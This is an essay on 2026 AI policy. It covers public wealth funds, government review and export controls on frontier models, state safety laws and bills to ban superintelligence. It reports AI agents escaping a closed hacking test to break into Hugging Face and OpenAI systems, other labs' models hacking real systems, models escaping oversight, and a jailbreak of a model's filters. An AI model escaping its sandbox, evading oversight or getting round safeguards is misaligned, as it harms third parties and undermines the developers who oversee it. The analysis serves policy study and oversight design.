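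A fund that starts small takes decades to grow large. If it reinvests all its returns, $1 trillion becomes $85 trillion in about 66 years at 7% annual growth, or about 24 years at 20%. Under Altman's 2.5% levy, the public would own about 22% of a company after ten years and half after about 27, provided the fund never sold a share. A government that expects mass unemployment within a few years would therefore have to take a very large block of shares at the start, as Sanders wants, or pay people out of taxes while the fund grows. It could use taxes to pay everyone $10,000 immediately, but that would take about 11% of national output.

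One advantage of shares in AI companies is that they should rise most in a future where AI replaces the most workers, so the fund would pay more when people needed it more. It would pay little if the companies turned out to be unprofitable, a possibility Fortune (2026) raises about Sanders's plan. Even then, taxpayers would have paid nothing for donated shares.

Alaska has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The dividend is around $1,000 a year, according to Prospect. The fund held more than $80 billion in 2025 for about 740,000 people, or roughly $108,000 each. Matching that amount for every American would take about $37 trillion.

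The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before the payments began. They found no overall fall in employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Employment probably held up partly because people spent the money locally, which created jobs. But $1,000 a year is too little to live on, and larger payments reduced work somewhat in an American experiment that Altman helped to fund. Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Compared with people who got $50 a month, they were about two percentage points less likely to work and worked about 1.3 hours less per week. That reduction would matter in an economy short of workers, but much less in one where AI has made jobs scarce.

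Alaska's dividend was also less secure than residents expected. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut it by half when oil revenue fell, and the state's supreme court ruled that legislators could decide its size each year. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising larger payments, and he then tried to cut the state university's budget severely. So voters kept control of the money, but the dividend competed with public services for it.

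### Who would vote the shares

Shares usually carry votes as well as a claim on profits, and Sanders wants both. Business Report's *Bernie Sanders proposes national AI wealth fund* describes a fund with some influence over how companies operate. With half the votes, the public could in principle stop a company from training a dangerous model, but the fund's managers would cast those votes. If the president could appoint and dismiss the managers, he would gain power over every large AI company without Congress passing a law on AI. The administration that designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk would then have had another way to pressure the company.

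An article from the Hoover Institution argues that the main difficulty with public funds is finding effective, independent managers and preventing political interference. Independence protects a fund from the president but makes its managers harder for voters to hold accountable. A passive stake avoids both problems by giving up influence over the company. In 2025, the US government took nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for $11.1 billion in subsidies, without a board seat (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*).

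Even a passive stake would give voters an interest in high AI profits. A safety rule that lowered the value of Sanders's fund by 10% would cut the annual dividend by about $100 per person. Norway limits this conflict by investing its fund only abroad, so the fund does not own companies that Norway regulates. The United States cannot do the same with an AI fund, because most of the leading AI companies are American.

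Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* reports that the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier prefer to regulate AI companies the way governments regulate airlines and drug makers. Regulation is probably the better way to control the companies, since a legislature can debate a safety rule openly and repeal it later, but it does not share their profits with the public. A government could do both if a fund held non-voting shares in the companies and a regulator that owned no shares set the safety rules, as long as the regulator's budget did not depend on the fund.

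### A company's own social contract

Some critics objected to OpenAI's paper because of who wrote it. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called it "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism" in Fortune (2026). He meant that OpenAI could look responsible by discussing distant reforms while building at full speed. In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) treated it as marketing by a company preparing to go public.

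OpenAI's record gave some grounds for suspicion. The company had opposed California's SB 1047, and its president, Greg Brockman, had helped to fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that fights state laws on AI. It was also easy for OpenAI to propose a tax without a rate and a fund without a source of money, because nobody could calculate what the company would have to pay. In a later post, OpenAI said it expected to support federal legislation that materially raised safety standards for the few laboratories at the frontier. It has also offered the fund a 5% stake in itself. Ekonomist reports that OpenAI hoped the offer would help it overcome political obstacles in Washington.

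Gardels shares some of the suspicion but thinks OpenAI filled a gap that politicians had left. A self-interested company can have a good idea, and it cannot control how others use the idea. Sanders, for example, cited OpenAI's wealth fund to support taking half of the company, ten times what Altman had offered. The more serious problem is that OpenAI, as in 2023, offered the public no say in whether to build superintelligence.

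searchlightinst, in *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*, thought the safety net too narrow. Temporary help for particular industries resembles Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct American programme for people who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Workers had to show that trade was responsible, and many who needed help did not qualify. It would be even harder to show that AI had cost someone a job, particularly if the employer simply never advertised it. General unemployment benefits avoid this problem but cost more.

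In *Welcome to the Machine*, Crews (2026) objects to the whole approach. He writes for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, and argues that entanglement between government and business is more dangerous than misconduct by private companies. Federal agencies already fund AI companies, buy from them and sometimes protect them from liability. More grants, partnerships and standards boards would favour the large firms that know how to get them, and smaller competitors would struggle with the paperwork. Crews would stop states from over-regulating AI, make sure data centres have enough power, and let growing prosperity reduce the need for welfare.

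Crews's warning about entanglement is a good reason not to let the state vote shares in companies it also regulates and buys from. It is a weaker objection to unemployment benefits, which don't give AI companies anything. He doubts that temporary programmes ever end, but Congress let the extra unemployment benefits of the pandemic expire in September 2021, and the monthly payments to parents ended that December. His alternative also assumes that people will share in the prosperity. They would if wages rose with output, but under full automation someone who owned no shares would get very little of it unless the government intervened.

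### What governments have adopted

By December 2026 no government had adopted OpenAI's programme, and Congress had passed neither Sanders's bill nor the taxes on capital. Other politicians had proposed alternatives. Senator Mark Kelly wanted a fund that AI companies would pay for, and Governor Newsom wanted a national fund with a major stake in the AI economy. Broadband Breakfast's *Gavin Newsom Proposes AI Equity Fund with Only a Few Details* (2026) found that Newsom's plan lacked detail.

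The Trump administration came closest to giving the public a stake in AI companies. In June 2026 Trump said that "pieces" of AI companies could go to the American public. Officials talked with OpenAI about donating shares, but Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI* reported that the two sides had not agreed final terms. Anthropic was reportedly not part of the talks. The government already owned parts of Intel and IBM, but *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) noted that no legal mechanism existed for distributing AI shares to the public. Abu Dhabi's government already had a stake in OpenAI through MGX, an investment firm it backs, which had co-led the company's funding round in March.

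None of these national funds would help a call-centre worker in Manila much. The Windfall Clause could have sent money abroad, but an American fund would pay Americans. Anthropic points out that only 52% of the world's population has any form of social protection, and many countries that lose jobs to AI will have no large AI companies to tax.

European governments have concentrated on owning computing capacity. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. She said that technological sovereignty as a whole would cost at least €500 billion. The EU's envoy for industrial AI wants Europe to have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030, according to EUbusiness's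 *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy*. The gigafactory budget is small beside the $300 billion that the big American cloud companies expected to spend in 2025.

Britain plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold between 2025 and 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 specialised chips. A cluster of 50,000 chips could train a model just above Biden's compute threshold in about 70 days. If Isambard-AI's chips were equally fast, the same job would occupy the whole machine for 21 months. Public computers of this size are more useful for research and for testing other people's models than for training models that compete with the most advanced ones.

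Officials can decide who uses a public computer, a power that shares do not give them. They could reserve time for universities, small companies and safety institutes that could not otherwise afford it. But Europe would still depend on chips from American designers, and a gigafactory that rented most of its capacity to large companies would do little for anyone else. Governments will have the most influence over who uses these computers before they sign the contracts, when they can still make public access a condition of funding.

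## April to August 2026: Who may stop a dangerous model

The plans for wealth funds and safety nets left AI companies to decide when a model was safe to release. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because it was so good at hacking. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access for defensive work, and on June 2 announced it would raise the number to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). No American law required Anthropic to limit access, so a less careful company could have sold the same model to anyone.

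### A voluntary review

The Trump administration disliked AI regulation but took the hacking risk seriously, and spent the spring arguing over what to do. An early draft of an executive order would have made government review of new models mandatory. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House abruptly postponed the signing of a later draft in late May. Trump signed the final version on June 2.

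The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs federal agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models do well enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence.

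An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the change because laboratories could now comply without delaying their releases, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). That makes companies more likely to take part, but the review normally has to fit into time they would have spent on other preparations anyway.

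The public learned little about how the reviews would work. The administration finished the detailed framework by August 3, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on September 10. There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests themselves secret, since they could help attackers, but there is less reason to keep voters from knowing what companies have agreed to do.

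### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Ten days after the order, the government stopped a model by other means. On June 9 Anthropic had released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to trusted partners, and Fable 5, which had filters to block dangerous hacking requests, went to everyone. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12 the company received a letter that barred all foreign nationals from using either version, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would turn off both versions for all customers because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

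The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could jailbreak Fable, meaning they could get round its filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the researchers' findings as routine defensive work. Fable had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when it repeated the test. If that is right, the letter denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese company. But Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, and the government published neither the letter nor its evidence.

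Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the directive's most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often used this power to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never as broadly as in this directive. The act also exempts most such decisions from the law that companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court.

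On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

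The June 2 order ruled out creating a licensing system but left the agencies' existing powers untouched. Because the government can shut down a company's best product by letter, the company has a strong reason to agree to a "voluntary" request. In practice, the United States had something like a licensing system for frontier models, but no law set out who needed permission or how to get it.

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports two views of the episode. Dean Ball, who had not yet joined OpenAI, could not tell whether it was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "simply cartoonish" either way. The security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by describing its product as dangerous. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch". Europeans had lost access to a product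 because of a decision by a government they could not vote out.

### Four ways to review a model

Two companies published alternatives that June. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), released on the same day as the order, would give the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates frontier models. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but it could only recommend changes. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which followed on June 10, would let the government block or deter a dangerous release. The European Union's AI Act is a fourth arrangement. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026.

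| | Who tests | Who decides | On what grounds | In what time | With what appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | The developer | Hacking ability above a classified level leads to a review, not a ban | Up to 30 days | The order creates no rights that a court can enforce |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | The developer | CAISI looks for severe risks and recommends remedies | A deadline set by law, after which the developer may release the model | CAISI issues no ban to appeal against |
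| Anthropic's framework | The developer and an independent evaluator | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a significant risk of catastrophe | No fixed limit, but the evaluator must have had enough time | Fast-track court review |
| EU AI Act | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | The developer at first, then the Commission | A breach of the Act, or serious concern about a systemic risk | No fixed limit | The EU's courts |

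Anthropic's framework covers four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would apply to companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It leaves several choices to legislators, including whether the agency could act by itself or would have to sue.

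In the EU, a developer can release a model without permission but must notify the Commission if the model crosses the compute threshold. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

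### One model under four sets of rules

Imagine that a large American company has trained a model called Heron with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to release it worldwide on October 1, without first giving it to trusted partners. Heron hacks better than any earlier model. The company hasn't noticed that Heron's filters fail to stop it from helping an amateur make a dangerous virus. Evaluators get the model on September 1 and need 45 days to test it thoroughly.

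Under the US order, Heron's hacking ability makes it a covered model. The classified test measures only hacking, so officials may never look for the virus problem. On October 1 officials still need two more weeks to finish the test, and the company is free to go ahead. Officials alarmed by their findings so far can ask the company to wait or send it another export-control letter.

OpenAI's blueprint does better on biology because CAISI would have to test for it. But if the law gave CAISI 30 days, it would miss the deadline and Heron would go on sale without penalty. If the law gave CAISI 60 days and the company had to wait, CAISI would find the problem in mid-October and recommend better filters. The company could still release Heron unchanged if it published CAISI's findings and its own response. Most companies would improve the filters, since selling a model after a public warning would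 frighten customers and invite lawsuits, but one running out of money might take the risk.

Under Anthropic's framework, giving an evaluator too little time, such as 30 days for a 45-day job, is itself a ground for action. The agency could seek a fine, or a ban on releasing further models until somebody completed the evaluation properly. That ban would not cover Heron if it were already on sale, which it might be, because the framework requires regular evaluations rather than one before every release. The agency could have Heron restricted after release, but only in extreme cases. Amodei compares the proposal to aviation rules, under which no new type of airliner carries passengers until the regulator has certified it. Legislators who want the same for AI would have to require an evaluation before a model's first release, which the framework does not clearly do.

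In the EU, Heron also goes on sale on October 1. The Commission has no deadline, but the public can use the model while its experts are still examining it. Once they find the problem, the Commission can ask for a recall. A recall works if the company sells access to Heron and keeps the weights, but not if it has published them.

So if the evaluators were late, Heron could reach the public with its flaw under all four arrangements. The main difference is that the delay would leave the developer free to carry on under OpenAI's blueprint but give the government a reason to intervene under Anthropic's.

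### What a missed deadline should mean

Khan's (2026) *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology as a detailed markup of OpenAI's blueprint, makes the deadline one of its main criticisms. Khan argues that an evaluator who cannot withhold permission is not really a gatekeeper, and that the deadline removes even the delay that companies would otherwise face when CAISI is busiest. Publishing the findings and allowing lawsuits may be enough for ordinary harms, but they are a poor remedy for an engineered epidemic, which a court cannot undo. OpenAI argues in its defence that no single gatekeeper should stand between a company and its customers, and Khan accepts this as a legitimate concern.

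Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. Whether that would help depends on how many models CAISI has to test. Suppose five laboratories each submit one model a month, and CAISI has three teams that each need a month per model. CAISI would receive 60 models a year and could test 36, so under OpenAI's rule the other 24 would go on sale untested. If those models had to wait, the queue would grow by 24 a year, and after one year a new model would wait about eight months. A short extension would not clear that queue, and an unlimited one would amount to a ban for some companies. CAISI would need more staff or fewer models to test. OpenAI wants only the most capable models tested, with clear rules on when a new version needs another test. That would probably help more than an extension.

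A bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, or roughly $1.7 million for each of 60 models if CAISI spent all the money on them. Khan expects skilled people to be scarcer than computing power because the laboratories pay far more than the government.

The deadline also gives the president and Congress a way to end testing without repealing the requirement. They could cut CAISI's budget, and models would pass by default. Under Anthropic's rule, an underfunded system might instead block every company. The companies would certainly complain, and voters would be more likely to notice.

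Khan also asks who would write the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, but there is no agreed way to do this, and CAISI would develop one with the laboratories it evaluates. A law that looks neutral can still favour the companies that helped decide what counts as dangerous. CAISI needs their help because they employ most of the experts, but it could publish its methods and keep the final decision for itself.

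### What the states require

Three American states had already passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, the narrower successor to the bill that Newsom vetoed, came into force in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

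New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect in January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. OpenAI says Illinois's SB 315 shares the core requirements of the other two laws, and Amodei also describes it as a transparency law.

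These laws give the public information it would not otherwise get, but they don't set up a system for approving or rejecting new models. The fines are also tiny for these companies. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so a $1 million penalty would be about 0.0001% of its value. Under Anthropic's framework, penalties would rise with a company's worldwide revenue.

Companies dislike having to follow different rules in different states, and the Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. Lathrop GPM (2026) connects the June order to a December 2025 order on overriding state AI laws. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress or the courts. Congress seemed unwilling in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill.

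OpenAI wants Congress to copy the states' main requirements, add a role for CAISI and then override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic would accept an override only after Congress passes a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and only for the functions that the law covers. States could still regulate matters such as child safety, and obeying the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

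Congress can abolish a state law in a day, but Khan expects the new tests and assessors to take years. If the override came first, California's reporting duties would disappear before anything replaced them. Congress could avoid this by letting the state laws lapse only once CAISI was evaluating models. It would also have to define "the same frontier safety risks" carefully. A state law against AI systems that help people commit fraud could be seen as ordinary consumer protection or as a rule about dangerous capabilities, and companies would have an incentive to argue in court that it was a rule about dangerous capabilities, so that the override would apply.

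### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an accident that testing before release would probably not have prevented. The company had been testing its models' hacking ability in a closed environment with limited internet access. According to DW, AI agents escaped that environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to achieve the test's goal. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of the site's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into some of OpenAI's systems. Anthropic and Meta then said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

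OpenAI (2026) says the unreleased model involved was a research prototype that it never meant to sell. A law requiring an evaluation before public release would therefore never have applied to it. The harm also happened during an evaluation, so more testing under the same conditions would have created more opportunities for an escape. OpenAI deactivated the prototype and asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the incident. Both have relevant expertise, but OpenAI chose them itself and was not legally required to hire anyone.

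None of the four arrangements handles this case well. The US order deals with models a developer plans to release. OpenAI's blueprint would have outside assessors look at powerful models in internal use, which would help. But its duty to report incidents covers only "deployed models", so the rules OpenAI proposed might not have required it to report its own accident seven weeks later.

Anthropic's framework would require companies to include especially risky internal models in their six-monthly reports, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, which the break-in did not. Deceiving the developer counts only if it greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test meant to provoke deception. Lawyers could argue for months about whether a hacking test is that kind of test. A simpler rule would require companies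 to report any case in which an AI system gets into somebody else's computers without permission.

The EU Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI intended to run a closed test, but its agents attacked real servers, so it is unclear whether the exclusion covers the incident.

The American government may already have the power to find out what companies run internally. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) proposed in May, in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, that it use the Defense Production Act to survey the laboratories every quarter, including about unreleased models. A survey would tell officials that a system like OpenAI's prototype existed, but it wouldn't let them stop a test, and the government could keep the answers from the public. The autumn's proposals for waiting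 periods and evaluators inside the laboratories come closer to dealing with the problem.

### How to limit a veto

A power to stop a model can protect the public from a reckless company, or help a president punish a company he dislikes. The Fable episode could have been an example of either. The administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk that spring, and it never explained publicly why it had restricted only Anthropic's models when other models could do the same things. Before the June letter, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned that the government's say over trusted partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. But officials had learned of a way round the filters within three days of the release, and a cautious government might well act before checking. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 also suggests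 that Anthropic was not the only company under pressure.

Anthropic's main safeguard is to limit the grounds on which the agency could restrict a model. The agency could act only if the required evaluation was missing, was inadequate or had found a significant danger, not on its own opinion of the risk. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike. On Anthropic's account of the facts, the Amazon report would hardly have met this standard, and if it had, the government would have needed to restrict GPT-5.5 as well. But one ground is that the evaluator was not qualified, and the government might decide who qualifies by issuing licences. An administration that wanted to block a company could then refuse to license its evaluator.

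It therefore matters who the assessors are and who pays them. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them at random in the most serious cases. Khan points out that, with only about five frontier laboratories, the government could do the work itself, perhaps sooner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the June order the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, because they take no money from AI developers. But these centres depend on the Defense Department, which was in a legal dispute with Anthropic. Since an evaluator can be independent of the companies but not of the president, it would be sensible to use both government and outside testers in a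 disputed case and publish any disagreement.

Courts can protect a company that the government has singled out, but they are slow. One of Anthropic's options would let the agency impose an emergency restriction that expires after a set period unless a judge upholds it. With a 14-day period, the controls on Fable would have needed a judge's approval to continue past June 26. They lasted until June 30 without it. A judge might have approved them, but the Commerce Department would have had to show its evidence to someone outside the executive branch.

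Publishing findings helps people outside the dispute. OpenAI's blueprint handles this well, since every evaluation would lead to a public account of what CAISI found and how the company responded. Some details have to stay secret, because a full description of a jailbreak would help people use it. The government could still have named the law it was using against Fable, the kind of danger it feared and the standard other models would have to meet. Congress could then have judged whether it wanted the president to have this power, and Anthropic's competitors would have known whether the same rule applied to them.

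## September 2026: Bills to prohibit superintelligence

Testing and licensing rules would let companies keep building more capable AI as long as each model passed. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, published a Statement on Superintelligence that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

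The first condition is hard to meet because nobody can test a superintelligence before it exists. Scientists would have to rely on theory and on experiments with weaker systems, and somebody would have to decide when enough scientists agreed. The second condition gives the public a say in whether anybody builds superintelligence, which OpenAI's proposals did not. But the Statement does not specify which country's public has to agree, or how anyone would measure public support.

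A year later, legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills that included the ban but left out the two conditions. Both bans would be permanent as written, but Parliament and Congress could each repeal theirs by an ordinary vote, without consulting scientists or the public.

### The two bills

The campaign group ControlAI wrote the British bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on September 8 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The MP needs only a title on the day and can supply the full text later. The definition in Sobel's bill, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, matches the one in ControlAI's full draft,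 except that "capabilities" has become "capability". The draft is therefore a good guide to what the bill would do, though Sobel could still change the details.

The Commons scheduled the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for November 13. Bills like this rarely become law without the government's support, which Sobel did not have.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on September 3. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on September 23 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The text is public, and both bills went to committee. They will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to introduce them again.

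Besides the ban, the American bill would pause development of "advanced" AI, which it generally defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that dissolves the company and cancels its charter.

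In an interview released on November 11, Casar called for a smaller measure, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, and thought some Republicans might support it, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports.

### Which definition would cover today's AI?

Congress could already draw on a definition of superintelligence in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers to put their most advanced models through an Energy Department testing programme before release or pay at least $1 million a day, but it would not ban superintelligence. The table applies this bill's definition and the others to a frontier model of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

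| Text | What counts | Does a December 2026 frontier model count? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | AI that works alone for long periods towards broad goals, matches or exceeds people in most fields, and might be able to change itself in ways that help it escape control (all three) | Arguably |
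| UK draft | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can disable or get round the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | Probably not |
| US summary, September 3 | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Probably |
| US bill as introduced | AI that exceeds people in most fields, or could destroy or disempower humanity | It depends on which people |
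| US bill's list of "precursor" traits | AI with any one of six traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research | Yes, by the sponsors' own account |

The sponsors of the American bill, Sanders and Casar, narrowed their definition in September. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks. Today's models arguably do that already, since they write software, prove theorems and pass professional exams. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI released its first Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president suggested the model might qualify as AGI. The bill they later introduced covered AI that exceeds people across "most domains", according to their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce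 Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

That definition is better, but it leaves a court to decide which people the AI should be compared with. A frontier model may already be ahead of the median adult in most fields of thought, but it is not ahead of the best specialist in each field. Genewein and colleagues avoided this problem by naming the comparison group, and a criminal law should do the same.

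The British definition is based on what a system could do to the state, not on how it compares with people. A narrow program that could shut down the army's communications might therefore count, while a system that excelled across the sciences might not if it had no way to resist the authorities. The definition's verbs are broad, though, and include "circumvent". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) mentions reports that AI agents from American laboratories had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Those agents circumvented some authorities, but hardly did the serious damage to national security that the definition requires.

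It is also unclear whether the British test depends on what a model has access to. A model in a sealed data centre may have the ability to disable a police force but no way to use that ability. If "can cause serious damage" refers to the model's present access, a developer could legally keep a very dangerous system by disconnecting it. If it covers any access the model might be given, inspectors have to guess what the system would do once connected.

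Sobel also backed an amendment that would define superintelligence as AI able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Requiring all three makes this definition much narrower, since some models have already escaped oversight for a time but none has upset relations between states.

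In practice, the American bill's list of six precursor traits matters more than its definition of superintelligence. As Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out, the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of these traits. They include hacking and the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the sponsors said in their press release that AI models can already do both. If they are right, the bill would outlaw the leading models now on sale, whether or not those models are close to superintelligence.

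### How the British ban would work

The full draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* mainly targets what it calls precursors, because by the time inspectors found a superintelligence, it might be too late to stop it. The draft treats computing power, dangerous skills and automated AI research differently.

The bill would require monitoring of computing power but would not limit it. The Home Secretary could designate companies that supply AI computing, starting with the largest. Designated companies would have to record who uses their chips, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, what for. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a customer it suspected of breaking the law, much as banks report suspected money laundering.

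For skills, the minister would have to write rules on avoiding "material" improvements in four of them:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into harmful actions
- obtaining or controlling enough money to buy services, staff or equipment
- designing, making or buying dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or armed drones

A skill counts only if the AI can exercise it with no more than token human involvement. The rules would require developers to filter their training data, avoid rewarding the skills in training, and watch for other abilities that improve these skills as a side effect. The minister would have to explain to Parliament how each precaution reduces the risk, and review that explanation at least every six months.

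The draft would make automated AI research an offence in itself. A company could not pursue the goal of having AI carry out a substantial part of AI research, including chip design and the production of training data, with "material autonomy". But AI has material autonomy only if no person specified or approved its plans before each important stage. The draft rules out token human involvement when it defines the four skills, but has no matching rule for material autonomy. A company might therefore stay within the law if a researcher approved every plan without reading it.

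The main offence is broader still. It covers anyone who develops superintelligence or facilitates its development, either intentionally or with "reckless disregard" for the risk. A person is reckless if there was a substantial risk and they ignored it, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have.

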